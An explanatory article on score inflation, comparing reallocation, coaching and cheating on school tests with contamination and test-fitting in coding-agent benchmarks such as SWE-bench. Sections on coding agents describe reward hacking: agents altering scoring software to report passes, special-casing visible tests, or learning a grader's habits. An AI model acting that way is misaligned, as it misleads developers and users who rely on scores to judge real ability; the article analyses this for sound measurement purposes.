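# Measuring real ability when familiarity with the test inflates scores, in schools and in coding agents

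## What a test score is meant to show

Educational measurement is the study of how to draw conclusions about people's knowledge from their answers to test questions. The basic difficulty is that a test covers only a small part of what the users of the score care about. A 40-question mathematics exam may have to stand for several years of mathematics. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty when they measure how well a model can program. They give it a few hundred tasks and treat the percentage it completes as a guide to how it would do on tasks they did not set.

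For both students and coding agents, a score can rise because the test-taker has become more able or because the test has become familiar. A class that has practised on old papers may score higher without knowing much more mathematics. An AI model may complete a programming task because the answer was in the text it was trained on. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) uses the term *score inflation* for a rise in scores larger than the improvement in mastery would warrant. An inflated score looks the same as one that reflects real ability, so detecting inflation takes evidence from outside the test.

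### Domain and sample

The *domain* is the whole body of knowledge or skill that a score should describe. The test contains only a sample of it. Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of the 10,000 most common words in a foreign language a student knows. Asking about all of them would take days, so the teacher picks 50 at random. If the student knows 6,000 of the 10,000, or 60%, the expected score on the 50 is also 60%, but the actual score will vary with which words are picked. Its standard deviation, which measures its typical distance from the average, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Testing more words would reduce it.

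Now suppose the student gets the list a week early and learns it. About 20 of the 50 words were new. The score rises 40 points to 100%, while knowledge of the domain rises only 0.2 points, from 6,000 words to 6,020. The student does know all 50 words, but the score can no longer be used to estimate how many of the other 9,950 the student knows.

School subjects are less orderly than word lists, and Koretz and Béguin describe them in more general terms. They treat a test as a collection of "performance elements", meaning everything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion that people draw from it. If πᵢ is a student's performance on element i, the score is some function of all the elements:

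ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

The *effective test weight* of an element is the partial derivative λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, or how much the score changes when performance on that element alone changes slightly. Its *inference weight* is its importance to the intended conclusion. The two seldom match. In one test that Koretz and Béguin mention, coordinate geometry had far more weight than the state's curriculum standards justified, because the question writers kept using it to pose algebra problems. Some elements, such as skill with a particular question format, affect the score but are irrelevant to the conclusion. A very large number of relevant elements are missing from the test, even when it touches every topic in the curriculum, because there are many ways to pose a question on any topic.

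For small changes, the score rises by about Σ λᵢΔπᵢ. If the inference weights were numbers wᵢ on the same scale, mastery of the domain would rise by Σ wᵢΔπᵢ, and inflation would be the score's rise minus this amount. Koretz and Béguin caution that inference weights are usually too vague to write down this way. Researchers therefore have to estimate inflation indirectly.

### Validity

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) produces with two other professional bodies. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, calls it the consensus definition, reached after a century of disagreement.

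Validity therefore belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score, and calling a test valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for. The same mathematics score may be good evidence that a pupil is ready for the next course but poor evidence of how well the teacher taught, because it also depends on what the pupil already knew. In the vocabulary example, the score of 100% still supports the conclusion that the student knows those 50 words, but no longer that the student knows the common words of the language, which is what the test was given to find out.

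### Why stakes matter

Testing only a sample of a subject does little harm as long as nobody prepares for that particular sample. Pupils who are good at one part of a subject tend to be good at the others, and Koretz and Béguin note that these correlations are generally high. A score on the tested parts is then a fair guide to the untested ones, and leaving parts out mainly adds random error.

The correlations between the tested and untested parts of a subject hold because ordinary teaching and study improve both together. But a *high-stakes test*, one whose results bring rewards or penalties to pupils, teachers or schools, gives people a reason to focus on what the test contains, by dropping untested topics or drilling incidental features of the questions. Performance on the tested parts can then improve without any improvement in the rest. Unlike random error, which can raise or lower a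 score, successful preparation of this kind always raises it, so averaging over more pupils does not remove the effect.

In 1979 Campbell stated the general version of the problem, *Campbell's law*: the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Koretz and Béguin see this as a reason to design tests in which inflation is harder to produce and easier to detect. They do not see it as a reason to give up on tests with consequences, because the net effect of such tests may still be strongly positive.

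### Parallel forms

One way to find out whether a score still stands for its domain is to give a second test that nobody has prepared for. The comparison works only if the two tests would have produced the same result without the preparation. Classical test theory, the traditional mathematical treatment of test scores, makes this condition exact. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

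X = T + E

A person's true score is the average they would get over many imaginary repetitions of the test, with no learning or tiredness in between. The error is the amount that luck adds or subtracts on one occasion, and it averages zero. Two tests are *parallel forms* if every person has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance on both. The theory also assumes that a person's error on one form is unrelated to their error on the other.

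Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true score and leaves X₁ − X₂ = E₁ − E₂. For someone who has prepared for neither form, this difference is only measurement error, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single form. If a group does much better on the familiar form than measurement error would explain, general ability cannot be the reason, because it contributes equally to both scores.

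Real forms only approximate the definition. Nobody can observe a true score, so test makers cannot confirm that two forms match for every person. Instead, they write both forms to the same plan, try out the questions, and compare the averages and spreads of the scores. Two lists of 50 words from the same dictionary will rarely be equally hard. Even if the average scores agree, a form with slightly more geometry will favour pupils whose teachers spent longer on geometry.

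Test makers also face a trade-off in how closely a new form should resemble the old one. Koretz and Béguin observe that test makers often repeat the same kinds of question from year to year, sometimes deliberately, and that this reduces unwanted differences between forms. Writers of test-preparation books look for these repetitions. A closer resemblance therefore makes the comparison fairer for unprepared pupils, but it also lets more of the preparation for the old form carry over to the new one.

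### The anatomy of a coding task

A *coding agent* is an AI model that reads, runs and edits code over many steps to complete a programming task. Researchers compare agents on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarking superficially resembles classical testing, since both average results over a set of items. But test developers in education and psychology usually start by defining what they want to measure. Benchmark developers, according to the paper, often leave that definition implicit in the tasks they collect, and validity is not their main concern.

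*SWE-bench* (2023) is one of the most popular benchmarks for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built it from about 93,000 proposed code changes ("pull requests") to 12 public Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem ("issue") and that changed the project's tests. Further checks left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers had screened for quality. Other developers have since extended the design to more languages and longer tasks, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts.

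The task django-11099 is small enough to show in full. Django is a framework for building websites, and it includes code that checks whether a username contains only permitted characters. Grosse reported a bug in this code in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The code compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `$` was meant to mark the end of the text. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break. The project's programmers fixed both of Django's username checks by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

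| Part of the task | In django-11099 | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The report of the line-break bug | Yes |
| Repository before the fix | Django's code with the bug still in it | Yes |
| Reference solution | The two edited lines | No |
| Tests that must start to pass ("fail-to-pass") | Tests that a name ending in a line break is rejected | No |
| Tests that must keep passing ("pass-to-pass") | Tests of behaviour that the fix should leave alone | Not as a list, though the repository usually contains them |

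Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests into the two groups by adding the project's new tests to the old code, running them, and running them again after applying the reference solution. They discarded any task in which no test changed from failing to passing. For example, one test in Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, from a later Django release, tries three acceptable usernames and five unacceptable ones, including the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The old pattern fails this test and the new one passes it. The same file contains tests of password rules, which the username fix should not affect.

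To score an agent, the scoring software repeats the procedure with the agent's edit in place of the reference solution. It restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the edit and runs all the tests. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the same rule in the official scoring service. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that the agent resolves.

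The agent's code does not have to look like the reference solution. Grosse had suggested changing the start of the pattern as well, from `^` to `\A`, but a Django contributor found that the two behave the same in this code and kept `^`. An agent in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) changed both the start and the end. Its edit does the same job as the reference solution, although the text is different. SWE-bench runs the code instead of comparing the text to allow for such differences.

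SWE-bench thus relies on two samples. Its tasks are a sample of programming work, and the tests for each task are a sample of what correct code should do. The second sample can be very small. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has 51 tests that must keep passing but only one that must go from failing to passing.

The sample of tasks is narrow too. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the 500 screened tasks come from one project, Django, and that the screeners expected about 90% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Brand and Denain conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects. This is much narrower than skill at software engineering in general. Working code may also fall short of what a project needs. *Research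 Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 18 real tasks attempted by early-2025 agents. The agents often wrote code that worked but that programmers could not easily use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the *harness*, the software environment that gives the model its tools and runs the scoring. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. A comparison between two models supports a conclusion about the models only if the harness is equally good for both.

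### Hidden tests and held-out tasks

Researchers use "held out" for both tests and whole tasks, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Hidden tests* are checks that decide the score on a task, and the agent is not meant to see them while it works. *Held-out tasks* are entire tasks, including the issue text and solution, that nobody shows to the agent or its developer until scoring.

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them. If an agent could read the username test above, it could add a line that rejects the exact text "trailingnewline" plus a line break. Every test would pass, but Django would still accept any other name followed by a line break. An agent that couldn't see the test would almost have to fix the general problem. However, hidden tests sometimes fail correct code.

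Hiding the tests does not prevent an agent from using a solution it already knows. The issue, the repaired code and the tests for django-11099 have all been on the public internet for years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's label, reproduced details of the issue, the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. A recalled fix rightly passes the hidden tests because it is correct, but it is poor evidence that the model could repair a bug it had never met. A school examination has the same problem if its questions and worked answers were published years earlier, even if the marking scheme is closely guarded.

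Only a held-out task rules out memorisation. Jimenez and colleagues proposed collecting new issues from after the date at which a model's training data ends, so that the data cannot contain the solution. Tasks can also be written privately and kept unpublished. A task that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data, so a task is held out only for a particular model at a particular time. A held-out task can still have visible tests. For example, a programmer might write a task this morning, which no model can have memorised, but leave all its tests in a folder that the agent can open.

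## How preparation raises a score without raising ability

Much preparation for a test is ordinary good teaching. If a school adds an hour of mathematics a week, or its teachers find a clearer way to explain fractions, its pupils will probably do better both on the test and on mathematics it leaves out. Other preparation improves the score and little else. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies kinds of preparation by their likely effect on what a score gain means.

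Koretz and Béguin's description of a test as a collection of performance elements comes from this earlier work. Each element has an effective test weight, which is how much it counts in the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it counts in the domain. Pupils and teachers can raise the score more than they raise mastery by working on elements whose test weight is larger than their inference weight.

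### Three sets of elements

Comparing the weights sorts the elements into three sets. Some elements, such as finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle, are relevant to the domain and appear in the test. Others are relevant but untested, so their effective test weight is zero. The rest, such as familiarity with how a particular test draws its graphs, affect the score but are irrelevant to the domain. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, draw the sets as two overlapping circles, one for what the test measures and one for what people conclude from it.

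Even an official state examination can leave a large share of the material untested. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes an analysis by Koretz, Holcombe and Jennings of mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts. Each state had a list of standards, the things pupils in a given grade should learn. Over three years, the eighth-grade tests covered 90% of the standards in Massachusetts but only 58% in New York.

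Even when a test covers a standard, it may use only a few of the possible forms of question. One New York standard expected pupils to apply percentages to tax, interest, sale prices, commissions and several other things. Of the 12 questions the state set on it in five years, 11 gave a starting amount and a percentage, and the pupil had to work out either the product or the new total. The other required the pupil to calculate a percentage change. A pupil who could find 20% of $60 but could not work out what percentage $12 is of $60 would have done well on these questions.

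Such patterns do little harm until people notice them. Ho and Polikoff stress that even a random sample of the domain can become a poor guide to it if the sample stays predictable from year to year, because teachers and pupils learn what to expect. Yet test makers have reasons to keep tests predictable. Predictability helps keep successive forms comparable, and Koretz points out that adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, and that surprises in a high-stakes test can provoke intense protests from teachers and parents.

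### Reallocation

*Reallocation* means moving effort towards the tested parts of a domain and away from untested parts that also matter. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests, warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. Little depended on most scores at the time. Koretz compares reallocation to a problem in the economics of employment. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, rewarding those duties can draw effort away from the rest.

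The effect on scores is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a domain consists of ten equally important skills and a test covers four of them, also with equal weight. Teachers spend more time on the four tested skills, and performance on each rises by 20 points. They spend less time on the other six, and performance on each falls by 5 points. Then:

Rise in score = (4 × 20) / 4 = 20 points

Rise in mastery = (4 × 20 − 6 × 5) / 10 = 5 points

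The other 15 points, or three quarters of the gain, are inflation. The pupils did improve at the four tested skills by as much as the score rose, but it is a mistake to treat the average for those four as the average for all ten.

The same arithmetic works for any number of equally important skills. If the test covers a fraction p of them, the tested skills rise by g points and the untested ones by u points, then:

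Inflation = g − [pg + (1 − p)u] = (1 − p)(g − u)

In the example, inflation is 0.6 × 25 = 15 points. It would still have been 12 points if the untested skills had stayed the same instead of getting worse, because mastery would have risen by only 8. Inflation disappears if the untested skills improve as much as the tested ones, which is roughly what people assume when they take a higher test score to mean that students are better at mathematics. It also shrinks as the test covers more of the domain.

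The calculation depends on the inference weights. Suppose the users of the score give each tested skill 20% of the weight and divide the remaining 20% equally among the six untested skills. The same changes in performance now raise mastery by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points, so only 5 points of the gain are inflation. Reallocation can therefore be an improvement if teachers move time from unimportant to important material. Two people who agree about every pupil's performance can still disagree about how much of a gain is real, because they want the score to describe different things.

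Koretz argues that a state can't settle the matter by declaring that its official standards are the domain. In his example, an employer near Washington, D.C., hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the capital. The three jurisdictions could have different standards, but the employer would expect the same mathematical competence from all the applicants. Matching a test closely to the standards, which educators call *alignment*, therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Koretz (2005) had already warned policymakers against relying on alignment alone.

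Ho and Polikoff cite evidence that schools have taken time from untested subjects and given it to tested ones. This reallocation between subjects may be bad for a pupil's education, but Koretz notes that it does not bias conclusions about the tested subjects. Pupils who spend less time on history and more on mathematics may really get better at mathematics. Their score becomes inflated only when someone uses it to describe a domain that includes the neglected material.

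Koretz cites several surveys in which teachers reported cutting back, within a subject, on content that the test left out. He also cites Jennings and Bearak, who found that pupils gained more on material weighted heavily in earlier years' tests. Reallocation would produce this pattern, although coaching could too.

### Coaching

*Coaching* here means preparing for details of a test that are irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it. In everyday speech the word can cover any extra tuition, including good teaching of the subject.

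Koretz and Béguin cite a guide to the tenth-grade mathematics test in Massachusetts. Pythagoras's theorem gives the longest side c of a right-angled triangle from the two shorter sides: a² + b² = c². Test writers usually choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, and few sets of small whole numbers fit the formula, so the guide advised pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who sees shorter sides of 6 and 8 can recognise them as twice 3 and twice 4 and answer 10, twice 5, without knowing the theorem. The same pupil could not work out the longest side if the shorter sides were 2 and 3.

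Some New York questions had the same weakness. One standard expected seventh-grade pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 4 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10³. Over four years, four of the five questions on this standard presented four numbers, all with base 10, and required the pupil to pick the largest. Koretz shows that a pupil can answer these by choosing the number with the largest small raised digit and, if two are tied, the one with the larger number in front. This works even if the pupil has no idea what an exponent is, but it would not help them work out how many times larger 6 × 10⁵ is than 3 × 10².

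Coaching distorts the score for an individual skill, which reallocation need not do. Suppose a school's pupils score 90% on Pythagoras's theorem. If their teachers have only reallocated time, that score can be accurate, and the bias enters when someone treats the combined score for the tested skills as a score for mathematics. If the pupils have memorised the ratios, the 90% already overstates their skill with the theorem, and the error carries over into the combined score.

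The ten-skill example can include both effects. Suppose 8 of the 20 points gained on each tested skill came from tricks that work only on this test. Each tested skill then really improves by 12 points, and mastery of the domain rises by only (4 × 12 − 6 × 5) / 10 = 1.8 points. The score still rises 20 points, so inflation grows from 15 points to 18.2. Testing the six untested skills would reveal the effect of reallocation, but detecting the tricks would require unfamiliar questions on the four skills already tested.

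The line between coaching and reallocation is not always clear. The Massachusetts guide also highlighted the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the test often included it. A pupil who learns this rule has learned some real geometry. Koretz and Béguin would still class this as coaching unless that particular rule, rather than some other fact about triangles, matters to the conclusion drawn from the scores.

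Coaching does not always make a score less accurate. If an unusual question format confuses pupils who know the material, practice with the format removes an obstacle. Koretz considers such cases rare and expects most coaching to inflate scores or waste time. He acknowledges that research on coaching is less developed than research on reallocation, partly because few studies have looked at the incidental details of specific tests. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless did so with mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. They found that questions that closely copied both the content and the style of others were generally easier than questions that shared only the mathematics. Style can therefore affect scores, but we can't tell from this result how much of any school's gain came from coaching.

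### Cheating

Cheating raises scores more directly, for example when a teacher changes pupils' answers after the test, and performance on the relevant elements need not change. Ho and Polikoff describe a Chicago study in which Jacob and Levitt looked for unusual patterns in test scores and concluded that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. In Atlanta, 11 teachers were convicted of racketeering after a cheating scandal. Koretz leaves cheating out of his proposals for test design because it can happen under almost any design.

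Researchers dispute how much of the problem comes from cheating. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the belief that high stakes inflate scores by causing teaching to the test. He traces the debate to Cannell, a doctor who found in the 1980s that every US state using nationally normed tests reported average scores above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating by educators.

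The remedy depends on how the score was raised. Locking up the papers and supervising the pupils can prevent cheating but cannot stop a teacher from dropping untested topics. Nor does coaching require a breach of security. New York State published every question after using it once, so anyone could look for the patterns. Those patterns prove only that schools had an opportunity to coach. Measuring how much they used it requires a comparison with results on unfamiliar questions.

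### From school tests to code

In a coding benchmark, the performance elements include everything about an agent's work that affects its score or matters to the code's users. They fall into the same three sets.

| Elements | In school mathematics | In a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and tested | Finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle | Rejecting a username that ends in a line break |
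| Relevant but untested | Seeing that the theorem applies to an unfamiliar problem | Correct behaviour on inputs that no test tries |
| Tested but irrelevant | Recognising the ratio 3:4:5 | Matching the exact wording of an error message, or the name of a function, that the issue never specified |

An irrelevant element can have a surprisingly large effect when an agent must pass every test to receive any credit, as in SWE-bench. Suppose an agent repairs the fault in 90% of its attempts, and in half of its attempts it happens to choose the wording that the tests expect. If the two are independent, the agent's score is:

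ζ = π₁π₂ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

The effective test weight of the repair is ∂ζ/∂π₁ = π₂ = 0.5, and that of the wording is ∂ζ/∂π₂ = π₁ = 0.9. So a small improvement in wording raises the score more than the same improvement in repair skill. An agent that learned the expected wording would double its score to 90% without getting better at repairs.

The whole 45-point gain would be inflation, because the agent's ability has not changed. Yet the new score would reflect its skill at repairs more accurately than the old one, much as practice with an unfamiliar question format can make a pupil's score more accurate. Comparisons between agents would be misleading, though, because an equally capable agent that had not learned the wording would appear only half as good.

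Training a model on one kind of task resembles reallocation. A developer might train a model heavily on small repairs to Python projects, the only kind of task in SWE-bench. If the model became much better at them, its higher score would be good evidence of that improvement, but weaker evidence that it had also improved at designing new programs or working in other languages. As with the ten skills, the size of the error depends on how much of programming the benchmark covers and how much the improvement carries over to the rest.

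Learning a grader's habits is closer to coaching. Suppose a benchmark tests search functions only on lists that are already in order. A model could learn to write functions that fail on any other list, and its score would overstate its ability at the skill being tested. Agents can also cheat, for example by altering the scoring software to report a pass. AI researchers call earning a high score without accomplishing the real task *reward hacking*. The term covers both this kind of tampering and code that an agent fits to the tests it can see.

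*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) draws a similar parallel with teaching to the test. It argues that as a benchmark gains influence, developers optimise their systems for it, directly or indirectly, until the benchmark may begin to measure familiarity with its structure. It also notes that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish sound reasoning from memorised patterns or the use of a search tool. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how much of any particular model's score comes from familiarity. Researchers have tried to measure this in coding agents by changing the tasks or hiding some of the tests.

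### Where the comparison fails

A pupil may memorise some ratios or a few sample essays, but a model can store answers word for word on a scale no pupil could match, and its training data may include every task in a benchmark. Researchers call it *contamination* when training data contains a benchmark's tasks or solutions. This can happen without cheating, since a developer who collects text from the public internet may pick up the solutions by accident.

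We usually trust a sample because performance on the tested tasks correlates with performance on the untested ones. Memorised answers also weaken that correlation, since recalling one solution may not predict whether the model can solve the next task. A few hundred tasks are a negligible fraction of all programming work, so p in the inflation formula is close to zero. If the model has memorised their solutions and gained nothing elsewhere, u is zero as well, and almost the entire gain is inflation.

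Researchers can also run a model many times, restoring the original files and removing any record of earlier attempts before each run. This comes close to the repeated testing of a pupil that is only hypothetical in classical test theory, and it lets researchers measure directly how much the model's results vary between attempts.

Repeated testing can also inflate a score. A developer can test many versions of a model on the same benchmark and keep the one that scores highest. Part of that version's lead may be luck, and part may come from a better fit to those particular tasks. This can happen even if the model has never seen a solution, because the developer's choices carry information from the benchmark into the product.

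Finally, a model's developer is also its teacher. An AI company may choose the training data, train the model, run the benchmark and announce the score, whereas in a state school system one organisation usually writes the test and teachers prepare the pupils. Much of the evidence about reallocation in schools came from asking teachers what they had changed, and some of the evidence about coaching came from published guides. The corresponding records for a model belong to its developer, who may keep them confidential or may not know which parts of the training affected the score. Training reinforces whatever earned a reward, so a model can learn what a particular grader rewards without anyone having decided to teach it.

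## Checking a school test against a second test

Pupils who score higher on a mathematics test because they know more mathematics should also score higher on other mathematics tests. Researchers use an *audit test*, another test of the same domain that nobody has prepared for, to check whether a gain on a high-stakes test carries over. If it does not, the gain may be inflated, but other differences between the two tests can produce the same result. Much of the research has gone into ruling out those differences as the cause.

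A test that worked well before it had consequences still needs to be checked against a second test. Ho and Polikoff credit Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence of validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test to hold schools accountable.

### The audit-test method

The researcher chooses an audit test that supports the same kind of conclusion as the high-stakes test. Either the same pupils take both tests, or pupils are randomly assigned to the tests so that the groups differ only by chance. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, describe this as the basis of most research on score inflation in schools. The researcher then compares the trends on the two tests.

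Two tests rarely share a scale, so researchers usually convert each gain to standard deviations (SD):

Gain = (later average − earlier average) / SD

Estimated inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test

Suppose the average on a state test rises from 650 to 662 and the SD is 40. The gain is 12/40, or 0.30 SD. Over the same period, the average on the audit test rises from 240 to 243 with an SD of 30, a gain of 0.10 SD. The estimated inflation is the difference between the two gains, 0.20 SD, which is two thirds of the state's reported gain.

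In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) preferred standard deviations (SD) to the percentage of pupils who pass, because one test's pass mark may be harder to reach than another's and because a pass rate misses improvement among pupils far above or below the mark. For scale, they mention that small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 SD.

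Comparing gains also removes any constant difference between the tests. Pupils may find the audit test harder, or put less effort into it, and so score lower on it every year. Subtracting the earlier result from the later one cancels this difference, but not a change in difficulty or effort between the two years.

In the United States the audit test is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that has tested samples of pupils since 1969. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more of a subject than a single test paper could. Trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give the test, and pupils do not receive individual scores. Ho and Polikoff describe the stakes as low but not absent, since states' results are public.

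In 2010, Koretz and Béguin described drawbacks of using NAEP as an audit test. It may not be suited to checking the conclusion people draw from a state's test, it is available only in some grades and subjects, and pupils may take it less seriously than the state test.

### A district's old test and its new one

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used an audit test that closely resembled the high-stakes one. A large, poor urban school district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to another, "Test B". By 1990 teachers had had four years to get used to Test B and had little reason to prepare pupils for Test C. The researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

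The researchers chose classes at random within schools and divided the schools at random into groups. One group took Test C, and others took either a parallel form of Test B or a new test with the same content in a different format. The classes that took Test C scored slightly higher on Test B than the rest of their schools, so they adjusted the schools' Test C results to allow for this.

The district reported scores as *grade equivalents*. On this scale, 3.7 was the national midpoint for third-graders in spring, and each 0.1 is one academic month. The table gives the median school's score.

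| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year as the district's test | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B in 1990, its fourth year | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the district's published scores fell by about half a school year when it changed tests and recovered over the next three years. But on Test C, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind the pupils of 1986, so the published results alone would have given the false impression that pupils had regained the lost ground.

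The published figures also understate the difference between the two tests in 1990. A grade equivalent compares pupils with a national sample, and Test B's sample was seven years newer than Test C's. Pupils in newer samples scored higher, so the same performance earned a lower grade equivalent. When Koretz and colleagues rescored Test C against a more recent sample, the median school fell to 3.7 in mathematics, six months below its score on Test B. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower on Test C, and one was more than three years lower.

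About 750 pupils took both Test B and Test C in 1990, so comparing their individual results avoids some of the difficulties of comparing school averages. In mathematics, the median pupil ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but at the 51st on Test C, a difference of about 0.41 SD if scores follow a normal distribution. In vocabulary, the median pupil ranked at the 48th percentile on Test B and the 35th on Test C.

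The difference in reading was much smaller, from the 42nd percentile to the 38th, and there was none in grade equivalents. This fits the district's own record, in which reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to be inflated. Yet reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, about as much as mathematics scores.

The new test covered the same content as Test B, but some of its questions required written answers and some had more than one correct answer. Such questions might be harder for any pupil, however well taught. To adjust for this, the researchers gave both tests in two other districts, where Test B was not high-stakes, and worked out which scores on the two tests corresponded. After the adjustment, the original district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test in mathematics and 7 points lower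 in reading.

Pupils may have had no reason to try on the researchers' tests. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils the parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official test. This form had the same content and format as the district's test but different questions and no consequences. If the pupils had not tried, their scores should have dropped.

| Subject | Percentile on the official Test B | Percentile on the parallel form |
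|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78 | 78 |
| Reading | 57 | 55 |
| Vocabulary | 61 | 63 |

The scores barely changed, so weak motivation is a poor explanation for a fall of 15 or 16 points on the other tests. The check isn't perfect, because pupils had just taken the official test, and that practice could have raised their scores on the parallel form and hidden some loss of effort. For this to explain the results, though, practice would have had to almost exactly offset the effect of low effort in all three subjects.

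Pupils' performance carried over to the parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind, but not to a different test of the same subject. They had therefore become good at something the forms of Test B had in common, rather than just memorising the answers to that year's paper. The common element could be the topics Test B emphasised, the style of its questions, or both.

Changes in the district's population do not explain the decline either. Scores on Test C fell somewhat more in schools where the share of minority pupils had grown, but on average that share had hardly changed.

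The experiment's published results cover only one grade in one district, and readers cannot check which district or which tests because the researchers had promised confidentiality. Phelps, who blames inflation on something other than high stakes, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case against high stakes relies heavily on this one study of an unnamed district. The researchers had a practical reason for the secrecy, since many districts refused to take part and one of the main sites withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. Researchers who wanted evidence from named places had to use tests that already existed.

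### Kentucky and the question of who takes the test

Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), a new testing programme, in the 1990s, and its scores rose quickly. In 1995, Hambleton and colleagues compared the results with those from NAEP, the audit test. Fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of an SD on KIRIS but had not risen on NAEP, as Koretz and colleagues recount in their 2016 paper. The gain reported by the state was three times as large as the benefit of small classes in Tennessee.

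Koretz and Barron examined the programme again in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), a study for the research organisation RAND. Koretz and colleagues list it among studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

Comparing averages can mislead if the mix of pupils taking the test changes. This became an issue after Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Schools could leave out some pupils with disabilities or limited English, and Wise calculated that the excluded share had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional 5% would have scored 1 SD below the others, leaving them out would have raised the average by about 0.05 SD without anyone reading better.

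Almost all of Kentucky's fourth-graders, including those NAEP had left out, had taken the state's own reading test. Wise used those results to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done on NAEP. An analysis of this kind found that the gain was as large as first reported, according to Hoff (1999) in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*.

Leaving more weak pupils out of NAEP makes the gain there look too large, and its gap with the gain on the state's test look too small. These exclusions can therefore hide score inflation, but they cannot make it appear where there is none. Leaving more weak pupils out of the state's test would make the gap look too large.

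### Texas and the question of content

Texas used the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to decide who could graduate from high school and to judge teachers and principals. Scores rose so much in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared these gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS, the Texas state test, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On NAEP, their scores rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for others, about as much as scores nationwide. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than the nation as a whole, and their gains on TAAS were larger still. Their mathematics had improved, but by less than their TAAS scores suggested.

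The racial gap in scores also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. On NAEP, the gap between white and black fourth-graders in reading was a full SD in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking. A ceiling on TAAS may explain part of this discrepancy, because some pupils had reached the top of the scale and could not show further improvement, and white pupils were more likely to be near the top. But the ceiling would also have held down overall gains on TAAS, so without it the gains on the two tests would have differed even more.

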